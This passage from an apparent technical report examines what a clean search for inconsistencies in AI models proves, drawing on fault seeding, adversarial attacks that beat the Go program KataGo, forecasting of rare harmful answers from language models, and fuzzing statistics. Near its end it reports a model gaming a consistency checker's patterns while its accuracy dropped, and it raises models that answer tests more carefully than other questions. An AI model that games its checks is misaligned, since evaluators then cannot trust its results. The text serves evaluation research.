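A tester can reduce the problem by planting flaws of many kinds and using the detection rate for the hardest plausible kind. Natural violations that other people found in the same model, or in an earlier version, also make good controls if the searcher has not seen them. They still tend to overstate the searcher's strength, because somebody was able to find each one. Developers may also have trained the newer model to remove the kinds of violation that earlier searches found, so the ones that remain may be those that such searches tend to miss.

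### Seeding faults and comparing two searchers

Software engineers also plant faults in the program they are testing, a method called *fault seeding*. The tester plants S faults and runs the search. If it finds s of the planted faults and n natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the estimated number of natural faults is

n × S / s

Suppose the tester plants 20 faults and the search finds 15 of them, along with 6 natural ones. If the search also finds about three-quarters of the natural faults, there should be about 8 of them, with 2 still undiscovered. If natural faults are only half as easy to find as planted ones, there should be about 16, with 10 undiscovered.

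When the search finds no natural faults, the formula gives an estimate of zero, however few planted faults the search found. The detection rate is more useful in that case. A search that found 15 of 20 planted faults would miss a single natural fault 25% of the time. If it misses each fault independently, it would miss both of two faults about 6% of the time and all of three less than 2% of the time. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against three or more faults but weak evidence against exactly one.

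Evaluators can also estimate the number of faults without planting any, by comparing what two independent searchers find. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. It uses the number of faults that only the first searcher found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found (*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, 2017). If most faults appear on only one searcher's list, many probably remain, and if the lists largely agree, few probably do (*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness*, 2014).

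Suppose Anna finds 12 kinds of violation, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ben found 6 of Anna's 12, so he seems to find about half of what exists, and his 10 should be about half of the total. The estimate is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, Anna and Ben have found 16 faults, so about 4 remain. By the same reasoning, Anna finds about 60% of the faults, because she found 6 of Ben's 10. The comparison therefore measures the searchers' strength as well as the number of faults. The searchers have to count *kinds* of violation, because two people searching a game as large as chess would rarely find the same position.

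If neither searcher finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Their agreement isn't evidence of strength, because two hopeless searchers would also both find nothing. To measure their strength by this method, Anna and Ben would have to search a model in which they do find violations, such as an earlier version. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, so a real study would need more searchers than this example uses.

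The simple formula also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 10 obvious violations and 20 obscure ones, and each of two searchers has a 90% chance of finding any obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each searcher finds 11 violations, about 8.3 of which the other also finds, so the formula gives a total of 14.6. The two have found 13.7 between them, so they would conclude that about one violation remains, when about 16 do. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists more elaborate versions of the method that allow for faults that differ in difficulty, searchers who differ in skill, or both, but these versions also require the searchers to have found some faults.

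*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) also notes that some software faults cannot occur until somebody fixes another fault that blocks them, so fixing one fault can increase the number that testers can find. Comparing lists of faults found in the current version cannot count the blocked ones. Similarly, researchers found a deeper weakness in a Go program only after they had blocked an easier way to beat it.

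### The record in Go

A search's *track record* is how often later searches have overturned its clean results. It shows how well the search has found natural faults, whereas positive controls test it on faults that somebody chose. The best-known case is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, using more than 15,000 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor). Self-play is a kind of search for weaknesses, because a version that keeps losing in the same way learns to avoid it. After KataGo's release in 2019, professionals and enthusiasts practised against it for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, then found weaknesses that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before.

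Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, or *adversary*, to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's neural network but not see inside it. The adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of KataGo's own, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

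Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired version. A tester who had skipped this step might have thought the problem solved. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo plays better with more *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it is much stronger than any human, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of games to this adversary. At 10 million visits, when a move can take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

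The adversary was a weak Go player that amateurs could beat. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

In the games that KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end and then collapsed, often a single move before the capture. If KataGo had really been winning and had played correctly, no reply could have put it in a losing position. The collapse is therefore a violation, but an ordinary search would have found it only by reaching such a position, and nothing in KataGo's self-play steered games towards one.

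### Versions built to resist

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against it, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved versions, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two defences of their own. The table gives the share of games won by an adversary newly trained against each version.

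| Version attacked | Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' hardened version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
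| Tseng and colleagues' redesigned version | A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. Against the December 2023 network, the adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. All the adversaries in the table used a variant of the ring, although amateurs easily learn to deal with it. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which they call the "gift attack" because KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. They found it by starting a new adversary from an early stage of training, before it had learned to make rings. The new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

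Each defence worked well against the adversaries that existed when it was built, so a search using only those adversaries would have looked convincingly clean. The same problem affects *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a network that takes in more of the board at once. In 24 of the old adversary's games, this design reduced the estimated probability that the attack would succeed from 70% to 24%. That experiment did not include a new adversary trained against this network, so the result is weaker evidence for the design than the percentages suggest. The newest KataGo network in the table dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

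The nine rounds of attack and defence also show how often training an adversary can fail when a weakness exists. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In three rounds, the new adversary did relatively badly, so the program it attacked looked robust. Yet the last adversary beat the programs from every round, even when they used many visits. Tseng and colleagues think those three adversaries did badly because they got stuck during training.

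If we count those three rounds as failures, the method succeeded against six of nine vulnerable programs, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 93% for the success rate. This count is crude, because each adversary started from the previous one and doing "relatively badly" is not the same as finding nothing. Results also depended on the starting point. Another adversary, trained against the final program but starting from an earlier stage, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Someone who had trained only this adversary could have concluded that the final program was nearly safe at high visit counts, although the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

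A tester can compare the compute used in a search with the compute used in successful attacks. An adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo could exploit only a version that barely looked ahead, and the one that beat KataGo at full strength took 14%. A search that found nothing using a thousandth of the model's training compute would therefore be poor evidence that the model has no weakness like the ring. Some later attacks took less than 14%, so that figure isn't a fixed standard, but a developer who reports finding nothing should say how much compute the search used.

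### Why the published record misleads

These cases don't show that nearly every clean search is mistaken, because a search that overturns a clean result is usually easier to publish than one that confirms it. Suppose 20 out of 100 clean searches missed a violation. Later searchers expose 15 of those 20 and publish a paper on each, along with five papers confirming other clean results. A reader who counts papers will think that 75% of clean searches were wrong, when the true figure is 20%.

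Counting clean searches as successes because nobody has overturned them leads to the opposite mistake. In the same example, five wrong results are still undiscovered, and many of the others may never have had a second searcher. Before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary, KataGo's years of public use would have counted as a success.

Zimmermann and colleagues' sample has the same limitation. Eleven of the 13 defences they tested had already been broken, so the sample cannot show what share of all defences have weak evaluations. The other two failed the test and were then broken, but two is a small number, and the researchers may have chosen them because they looked doubtful. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. To estimate fairly how often a search that finds nothing is wrong, somebody would have to list a set of such searches before knowing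 which were wrong, have a stronger searcher repeat every one, and publish all the results, including the uninteresting ones.

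## What do near misses and the pace of discovery add?

Testers who find no violations can still record how large each discrepancy was and whether each test reached anything new. Suppose two testers each run 10,000 tests with a violation threshold of 0.75 and find no violations. The first sees no discrepancy above 0.06, but the second sees one of 0.74. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound on the violation rate, yet the second has much more reason to expect a violation soon.

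### Reading the sizes of near misses

Leela's mirror test resembles the second case. None of the 400,000 comparisons differed by more than 0.75, but about 280 differed by more than 0.1, about 40 by more than 0.25, and at least one by more than 0.5. Fluri and colleagues report the share above 0.5 only as below 0.01%, which could mean up to 40 positions. If there were four, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the count to a tenth. Another cut of the same proportion would leave an expected 0.4 positions above 0.75, or one in a million. The absence of differences above 0.75 only places their rate between zero and 1 in 134,000. The near misses suggest where in that range the rate lies, and that it isn't zero.

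Leela's results on boards without pawns show why such extrapolation is risky, because they include discrepancies large enough to check a forecast against. Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's evaluations of 200,000 random boards with those of the same boards rotated or reflected. The last column of the table is a forecast from the first two rows alone, assuming that each increase of 0.05 in the size of the discrepancy cuts the number of boards by the same factor, 3.3.

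| Discrepancy above | Share of boards | Number of boards | Forecast from the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.2% | 40,400 | |
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 12,200 | |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 1,200 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 180 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.02% | 40 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | below 0.01% | fewer than 20 | 0.000005 |

The forecast is too low by a factor of about 200 at 0.5 and almost 20,000 at 0.75. A tester who had seen only the small discrepancies would have thought large ones practically impossible. The two kinds may have different causes. Ordinary imprecision in Leela's search could produce many small discrepancies, while a large one might require Leela to miss a winning tactic in one orientation of the board and find it in another. In that case, a tester could learn little from the number of small discrepancies about how often Leela misses a tactic.

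Forecasts that start from the larger discrepancies do better, at least over a short distance. The number of boards above a given discrepancy falls by a factor of 4.5 between 0.5 and 0.75. Another drop by the same factor would leave about 9 boards above 1.0, while a power law would leave about 14. Both forecasts fit the result of fewer than 20. Above 1.5, the first forecast is 0.4 boards and the second is 3. The second also predicts about one board above 2.0, which is impossible because Leela's evaluations only run from −1 to 1.

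The sizes of the discrepancies also depend on how the tester chose the inputs. When Fluri and colleagues sampled boards at random with Leela searching 1,600 nodes, 0.05% of discrepancies were above 0.5 and 0.01% were above 0.75, a drop by a factor of five. In the most successful run of their genetic algorithm, the share fell only from 0.5% to 0.2% between the same thresholds. A curve fitted to the near misses of a directed search is therefore not a sound basis for predicting a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

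### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Many failures do not come in degrees. A language model either gives dangerous instructions or refuses, so a clean test seems to record only a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) obtains a graded measurement by using the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. It defines a question's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A question that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, even though a single test would almost certainly produce a refusal.

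Their forecast uses the questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. A developer first draws a sample of questions, say 1,000, and estimates the elicitation probability p of each. This can mean sampling many answers, or calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer. The developer then converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises, and keeps the ten highest scores. About 1 question in 1,000 reaches the highest of these, and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth. The developer fits a straight line to the ten points,

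log(share of questions that reach ψ) = aψ + b

and extends it. To forecast the worst of n questions, the developer sets the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converts this score back into a probability.

The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the 1-in-100 question has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^-6) and the 1-in-1,000 question has one of 1 in 10,000 (10^-4). −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a probability of about 1 in 460 (10^-2.67), and the worst of 100,000 will have one of about 1 in 60 (10^-1.78). The developer would forecast a serious weakness without having seen any harmful answers.

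The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of values above a high level falls in a straight line as that level rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores are of this type. They motivate the assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, and then test it on data.

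For the main test, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions were to give a specific harmful answer to each question. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of sample size and number of questions forecast, 72% of forecasts were that close.

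The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of *all* the questions, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, so the bulk of the results was a poor guide to the extremes, as with Leela's boards.

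Jones and colleagues also forecast how many questions would have an elicitation probability above some threshold when very few or none in the sample did. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, compared with several thousand for the simpler method. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for any useful harmful information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would elicit such information in more than half its attempts.

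A model can be unsafe in heavy use even if each question has a low probability of producing a harmful answer. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this the *aggregate risk*, and found that it can be high even when no individual question is especially risky.

All these forecasts assume that the questions in use come from the same distribution as the test questions. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks that assumption. The forecasts also rest on ten questions, so another sample could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many questions as the sample. They expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

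A consistency tester could use the same method with sets of questions. For each event and its negation, the tester would sample many pairs of answers and record how often the two probabilities add up to a number that differs from 1 by more than the threshold. A pair of questions that exceeds the threshold in 2% of samples would usually pass a single test, but it would count as a near miss. This wouldn't work for Leela as Fluri and colleagues ran it, because their settings made it always give the same evaluation of the same position. Each comparison therefore exceeds the threshold either always or never, and the only graded measurement is the size of the discrepancy.

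### Counting what appeared only once

A tester can also ask whether the search was still turning up new kinds of behavior when it stopped. Böhme took his method for this from ecology. An ecologist collecting insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but can estimate the chance that the next insect will belong to a new one. In software testing, Böhme treats each test input as an insect, and its species is something the program does with it, such as following a particular path through the code.

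The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. German operators chose a three-letter code for each message from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a code he had not yet seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability is

f1 / n

where n is the number of messages and f1 the number of codes that have appeared exactly once. In a simulation in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, 2,000 messages contained 1,009 different codes, of which 802 appeared only once. The estimate is therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a code that was not among the 1,009.

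The estimate works because codes that have appeared only once are rare, and those that have not appeared are typically rarer still. If many codes have appeared only once, probably many more have not appeared at all.

Böhme treats an undiscovered bug as one more species that no test has reached. The residual risk, which is the chance that the next test reveals a bug, therefore cannot exceed the chance that it reveals anything new. Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 inputs without a crash, and 12 paths through the program occur exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 12/10,000, so the residual risk should be no more than about 1 in 830.

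The rule of three gives a tighter limit here, 3 in 10,000, without any information about paths. It will usually be tighter when the tests are independent and more than three species have appeared only once. The estimate is also not a guaranteed bound. If every input took the same path, f1 would be zero, but a bug could still occur on that path once in 10,000 inputs.

The count of new species is more useful for judging which kinds of input the tests have covered. Suppose two fuzzers each run 10,000 inputs without a crash, but the first is still reaching new paths every few minutes and the second has reached none for hours. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound on the crash rate. The second fuzzer has probably taken nearly every path that its inputs can reach. But if people use the program differently from the fuzzer, they may spend much of their time on paths that the first has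 barely touched.

### When one test reaches many new things

Good–Turing is simplest when each test belongs to exactly one species. But a single input to a real program can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, because they lie on the same path. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely visited branch about 1,000 steps long. After 99 tests, four pieces of code have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0.04. When the hundredth test enters the long branch, the number of pieces that have appeared exactly once rises to 1,021 and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

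Their solution is to count *tests* instead of pieces of code. The estimate becomes

(number of tests that reached something no other test reached) / n

and in the example it rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. Lee and Böhme adapted it from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who had been thinking about classical Chinese poems of four seven-character lines, in which many characters that occur only once can appear together in a line.

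They tested both estimates on eight widely used programs by running the fuzzer for twice as long and counting how often the second half reached something new. After 24 hours of one run on the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code had been reached exactly once, by only 59 tests. When the fuzzer ran as many tests again, 58 of them reached new code. The new estimate was almost exactly right, and Good–Turing was about seven times too high. Across the eight programs, the median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of Good–Turing's.

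Good–Turing's overestimate is conservative, but it wastes time. For the database SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. A tester waiting for the new estimate to reach that level would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, while one who relied on Good–Turing would have continued for almost six hours.

Even the new estimate is a poor measure of the risk from bugs, because most new code contains none. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the new estimate overstated the residual risk by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, and Good–Turing overstated it by a factor of roughly 125 to 3,600. A tester can use either figure as a cautious upper limit on the probability of a failure, but not as the probability itself.

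### When the search learns from its finds

These estimates assume that every test comes from the same distribution, but the most successful fuzzers violate this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, they save it and alter it to make further inputs. One find therefore makes related finds more likely, and the chance of discovering a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error *adaptive bias*.

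Suppose an input must pass two checks to reach a bug, and a random input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing each. A fuzzer that starts afresh each time needs about 100 million inputs to pass both. A fuzzer that saves the input that passed the first check needs about 10,000 more to pass the second. Once it has saved that input, each new test is 10,000 times more likely to reach the bug, so an estimate of that chance based on the earlier tests would be far too low.

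Böhme had been more optimistic in his 2018 study. He ran a fuzzer of this kind on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the ordinary estimates became more accurate as the search went on. The 2021 paper introduced two types of estimates designed for adaptive bias. One counts only what has happened since the fuzzer last saved an input. The other keeps a separate record for each saved input and averages the records, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input.

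Lee and Böhme tested one estimate of each type on their eight programs. The first was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The second was too high by a factor of about 70, and counting tests instead of pieces of code reduced this to about 33. One reason for the remaining error is that the fuzzer keeps saving inputs it has not yet had time to alter, and the method assigns each of these a high default value.

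The genetic algorithm that searched for inconsistent chess positions is also subject to adaptive bias, so a slow start would not show that it was about to stop finding them.

### Choosing the species in a search for inconsistencies

A consistency tester who wants to use these estimates has to decide what counts as a species, because chess positions and forecasting questions don't come with a path through readable code. The tester has to be able to record the species automatically for every test. The species also have to be related to violations, or discovering new ones will give no information about the risk.

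The estimate can depend heavily on how finely the tester divides cases into species. If every chess position is its own species, almost every test finds a new one and the estimate is close to 100%. If all middle games are one species, the estimate is zero after two tests. A tester could choose a level in between, such as the combination of pieces on the board, or for forecasts the combination of rule, topic and wording. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean that about one test in 1,000 will have a new combination. The model could still be inconsistent on familiar combinations. For example, Leela could misjudge one in a million positions with two rooks against a queen, and a tester who had seen 500 positions of that kind would have no reason to suspect it.

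Near misses are probably better species because they are more closely connected to violations. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 pairs of forecasting questions with a threshold of 0.2. No pair exceeds it, but 60 exceed 0.1. The tester sorts these 60 by apparent cause and finds that 50 involve dates, five involve double negatives and the other five each have a different cause. The chance that the next pair reveals a new kind of near miss is about 5 in 10,000. If all 60 had involved dates, the tester could be more confident of having seen the main weakness. The sorting relies on judgement, though, and someone who divided the date problems into 20 kinds would get a higher estimate from the same data. A large violation could also have a cause that never produces a near miss, as the thick tail of Leela's discrepancies suggests.

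### What a larger budget buys

One way to address doubts left by a clean search is to run it for longer. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much extra searching helps by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines. If doubling the machines uncovers one new bug in a day, finding a second takes four times the original number and finding a third takes eight times. They found the same pattern for new pieces of code. However, twice as many machines found the same known bugs in half the time.

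Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by taking the records of ordinary runs and dividing the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if the fuzzer had produced inputs that much faster. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so finding new bugs would take more machines in practice.

Their explanation starts from a formula for the expected number of bugs that n random tests find. If bug i has probability p_i of appearing in any one test, this number is

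Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Each bug adds almost nothing to the expected number found until the number of tests, n, approaches 1/p_i, and soon afterwards it adds almost one. Suppose a program has 32 bugs, and the probabilities that a test triggers them are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to about one in 4 billion. A thousand tests will find about 10 of them, a million about 20, and a billion about 30, so finding the last 10 of those 30 takes about a thousand times as many tests as finding the first 20.

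The result depends on this wide variation in how rare the bugs are. If only one bug is left, or if all the bugs are equally rare, doubling the search effort roughly doubles a small chance of success. Böhme and Falk therefore call their finding an empirical law, and it had exceptions. On three of the six programs they ran with the second fuzzer, new discoveries took even more effort than the law predicts. On the library libxml2, progress suddenly sped up partway through the search, then settled into a new steady pace, so a slowdown does not prove that a search is nearly finished.

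Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with a company that has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines. It runs its fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month should find at most another five. For an attacker with 5 million machines, they put the chance of finding one at about 15% or less. That estimate seems too low, since five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

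The same reasoning applies to a search for inconsistencies if violations differ as widely in rarity as bugs do. Suppose a tester expects 0.1 undiscovered kinds of violation for each factor of ten in rarity. Extending a clean search from 10,000 tests to 100,000 then has about a 10% chance of finding one. Extending it from 1 million to 10 million has the same chance but takes 9 million more tests instead of 90,000. Doubling the length of a clean search therefore adds little evidence about very rare violations. A short search of an untested model is well worth the effort, because a few tests are enough to find the common violations.

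Sharing discoveries between machines makes a directed search stronger. In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 feedback-driven fuzzers that did not share their saved inputs did not scale much better than 32 fuzzers without feedback. But 32 machines that share everything count as a single campaign, so someone with a fixed budget has to choose between one strong campaign and several weaker ones whose results can be checked against each other.

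The law describes what happens when the same searcher gets more resources, but a new kind of searcher can change the probabilities. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the pair's results, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed. For example, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a program's inputs covers more code with a fraction of the computing, because it wastes fewer tests on inputs that the program would reject immediately.

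In the example with 32 bugs, making every bug a thousand times easier to find would help as much as running a thousand times as many tests. Making only the rarest bug easy to find would help even more if the other 31 had already been found. The old searcher would need about 4 billion tests on average to find that last bug, but a new one that finds it once in 1,000 tests may need only an afternoon. So once each new discovery takes far more tests than the last, a clean search is good evidence about what more of the same searching would find, but much weaker evidence about what someone with a better idea would find.

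## Can a model pass the search and still be inconsistent elsewhere?

A strong search can find no inconsistencies and still reveal little about how consistent the model is elsewhere. This happens if the developer has already trained the model on the same checks, if the model answers tests more carefully than other questions, or if finding the remaining inconsistencies would take more computing than is feasible.

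### Improving one check may not improve the others

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo more consistent by changing their instructions. They assumed that some instructions would improve the models' results on some checks. They wanted to know whether improving results on one check would improve or worsen results on the others, because a developer can train and test a model only against a finite list of rules, not against consistency in general.

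For negation, they told the models to write down the opposite question first and then answer both together, so that a model would consider the same two questions whichever one it was given. For paraphrases, they told the models to restate each question in a standard form and answer the restated version. The table shows the share of strong violations, those above the threshold of 0.2.

| Model and instructions | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
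|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation instructions | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase instructions | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation instructions | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase instructions | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

The negation instructions reduced GPT-4's strong negation violations from 19 to 5 of 175 pairs. Under the same instructions, its paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 and its Bayes violations from 30 to 35 of 51. Fluri and colleagues call the first increase slight and the second not significant, and chance could account for both. GPT-3.5-turbo's Bayes violations fell under these instructions, so the side effects differed between the models. The paraphrase instructions did not improve paraphrase consistency in either model.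 A tester who had searched only negation pairs would have seen GPT-4's violations fall by almost three quarters and had no reason to suspect that the other checks had not improved.

Paleka and colleagues repaired the model's forecasts rather than its instructions. For each question, their program writes a related one, such as the negation, and asks the model both. It then replaces the two probabilities with the consistent pair that a trader betting against the model's forecasts would choose, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question. If the model gives an event 60% and its negation 50%, the program returns about 55%. The repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. If a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the repaired forecasts for the first two are about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. Paleka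 and colleagues therefore also tried applying the repair up to four times in a row.

The repaired forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, and using the negation and paraphrase checks together improved consistency on both. But consistency on the other checks did not reliably improve. The experiments were preliminary and covered one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and three of the ten checks.

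A forecaster can pass many consistency checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. By their definitions, it passes seven of their ten checks in all. One of the three it fails is the check for conditional probabilities. It gives 50% to P, 50% to Q if P happens, and 50% to both happening, but the last figure should be the product of the first two, which is 25%.

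### Does training for consistency carry over?

Training has produced larger gains than instructions did. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct the forecasts of GPT-5.1, a much larger one. For each question, another model wrote the opposite question and a series of events in which each implies the next. Where possible, it also wrote a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 forecast each of these separately. The small model then read the whole group and GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revised every forecast.

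On new questions, the squared error fell by 89% for negation and 90% for sets of alternatives, and the average violation on the ladders fell by 83%. Squaring exaggerates the first two improvements. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the sum of a negation pair and 100% fell from about 22 percentage points to 7.

The test questions were new, but the three rules were the ones used in training, so the results do not show whether the forecasts also became more consistent with Bayes' rule. The trained model also sees related questions together, and the method does not make its answers agree if two related questions are put in different groups. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify how the questions are related and that cost prevents them from reconciling large numbers of forecasts.

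One of their comparisons does suggest that a model can gain some consistency without training on the rules. A version rewarded only for accuracy and for staying close to GPT-5.1's forecasts still cut the combined error on negation and alternatives by 52%, and violations on the ladders by 37%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also trained a model for accuracy and calibration but not for consistency. It improved on most of Paleka and colleagues' checks but got worse on negation.

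Yuan and colleagues also tried simple arithmetic corrections, which show that improving the result on one check can worsen it on another. One correction pulls all the probabilities in a group towards the group's average, measured in log-odds. This cut violations on the ladders by 43%, because forecasts in the wrong order moved closer together, but it raised the negation error by 67%. Suppose a model gives an event 80% and its negation 20%, which is consistent, and the group's average is 20%. Moving both forecasts halfway towards the average gives 50% and 20%, which sum to 70% instead of 100%.

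Training carries over to new cases under the same rule. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to imitate tosses of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then asked it to state the biases. When the model had not been told a coin's bias, the bias it stated initially bore little relation to the tosses it produced. They then trained the model on 40 of these coins, rewarding it when the stated bias predicted its tosses. On ten coins left out of this training, R², which measures how well the stated biases matched the tosses, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model taught the true biases of the 40 coins directly did about as well on the ten, with an R² of 0.62.

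Researchers also use the term "consistency training" for teaching a model to ignore irrelevant features of a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used it to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's opinion (*sycophancy*) or to comply with a harmful request wrapped in special text (a *jailbreak*). *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training carries over between problems, and found that this depends on the method and the problem. One method of training against jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, and a different method of training against sycophancy also reduced jailbreaks. But when used to reduce the signs of frustration that a model shows after repeated rejection, three methods that act on the model's internal states increased them and also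 weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests.

Training against a fixed check can also teach a model to satisfy the check's wording. *CLARity* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was rewarded for consistent reasoning whenever its text matched set patterns. The model learned to write shorter answers that fit the patterns, so a search using the same patterns would have rated it highly, but its accuracy on the validation questions dropped by 11.4% and it hardly improved on questions from other fields.

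### Holding checks back

The usual safeguard is to hold some checks back so that the developer never trains on them. Suppose a search would normally catch 90% of inconsistent models, but a developer trains a model on the search's checks until it passes. If 80% of models that are still inconsistent elsewhere can now pass, passing favours consistency by only 1.25 to 1. Passing a weaker check that the developer has never used, and that catches half of all inconsistent models, favours consistency by 2 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would put the chance of inconsistency at 44% if the model passed the search it was trained on, or 33% if it passed the unused check.

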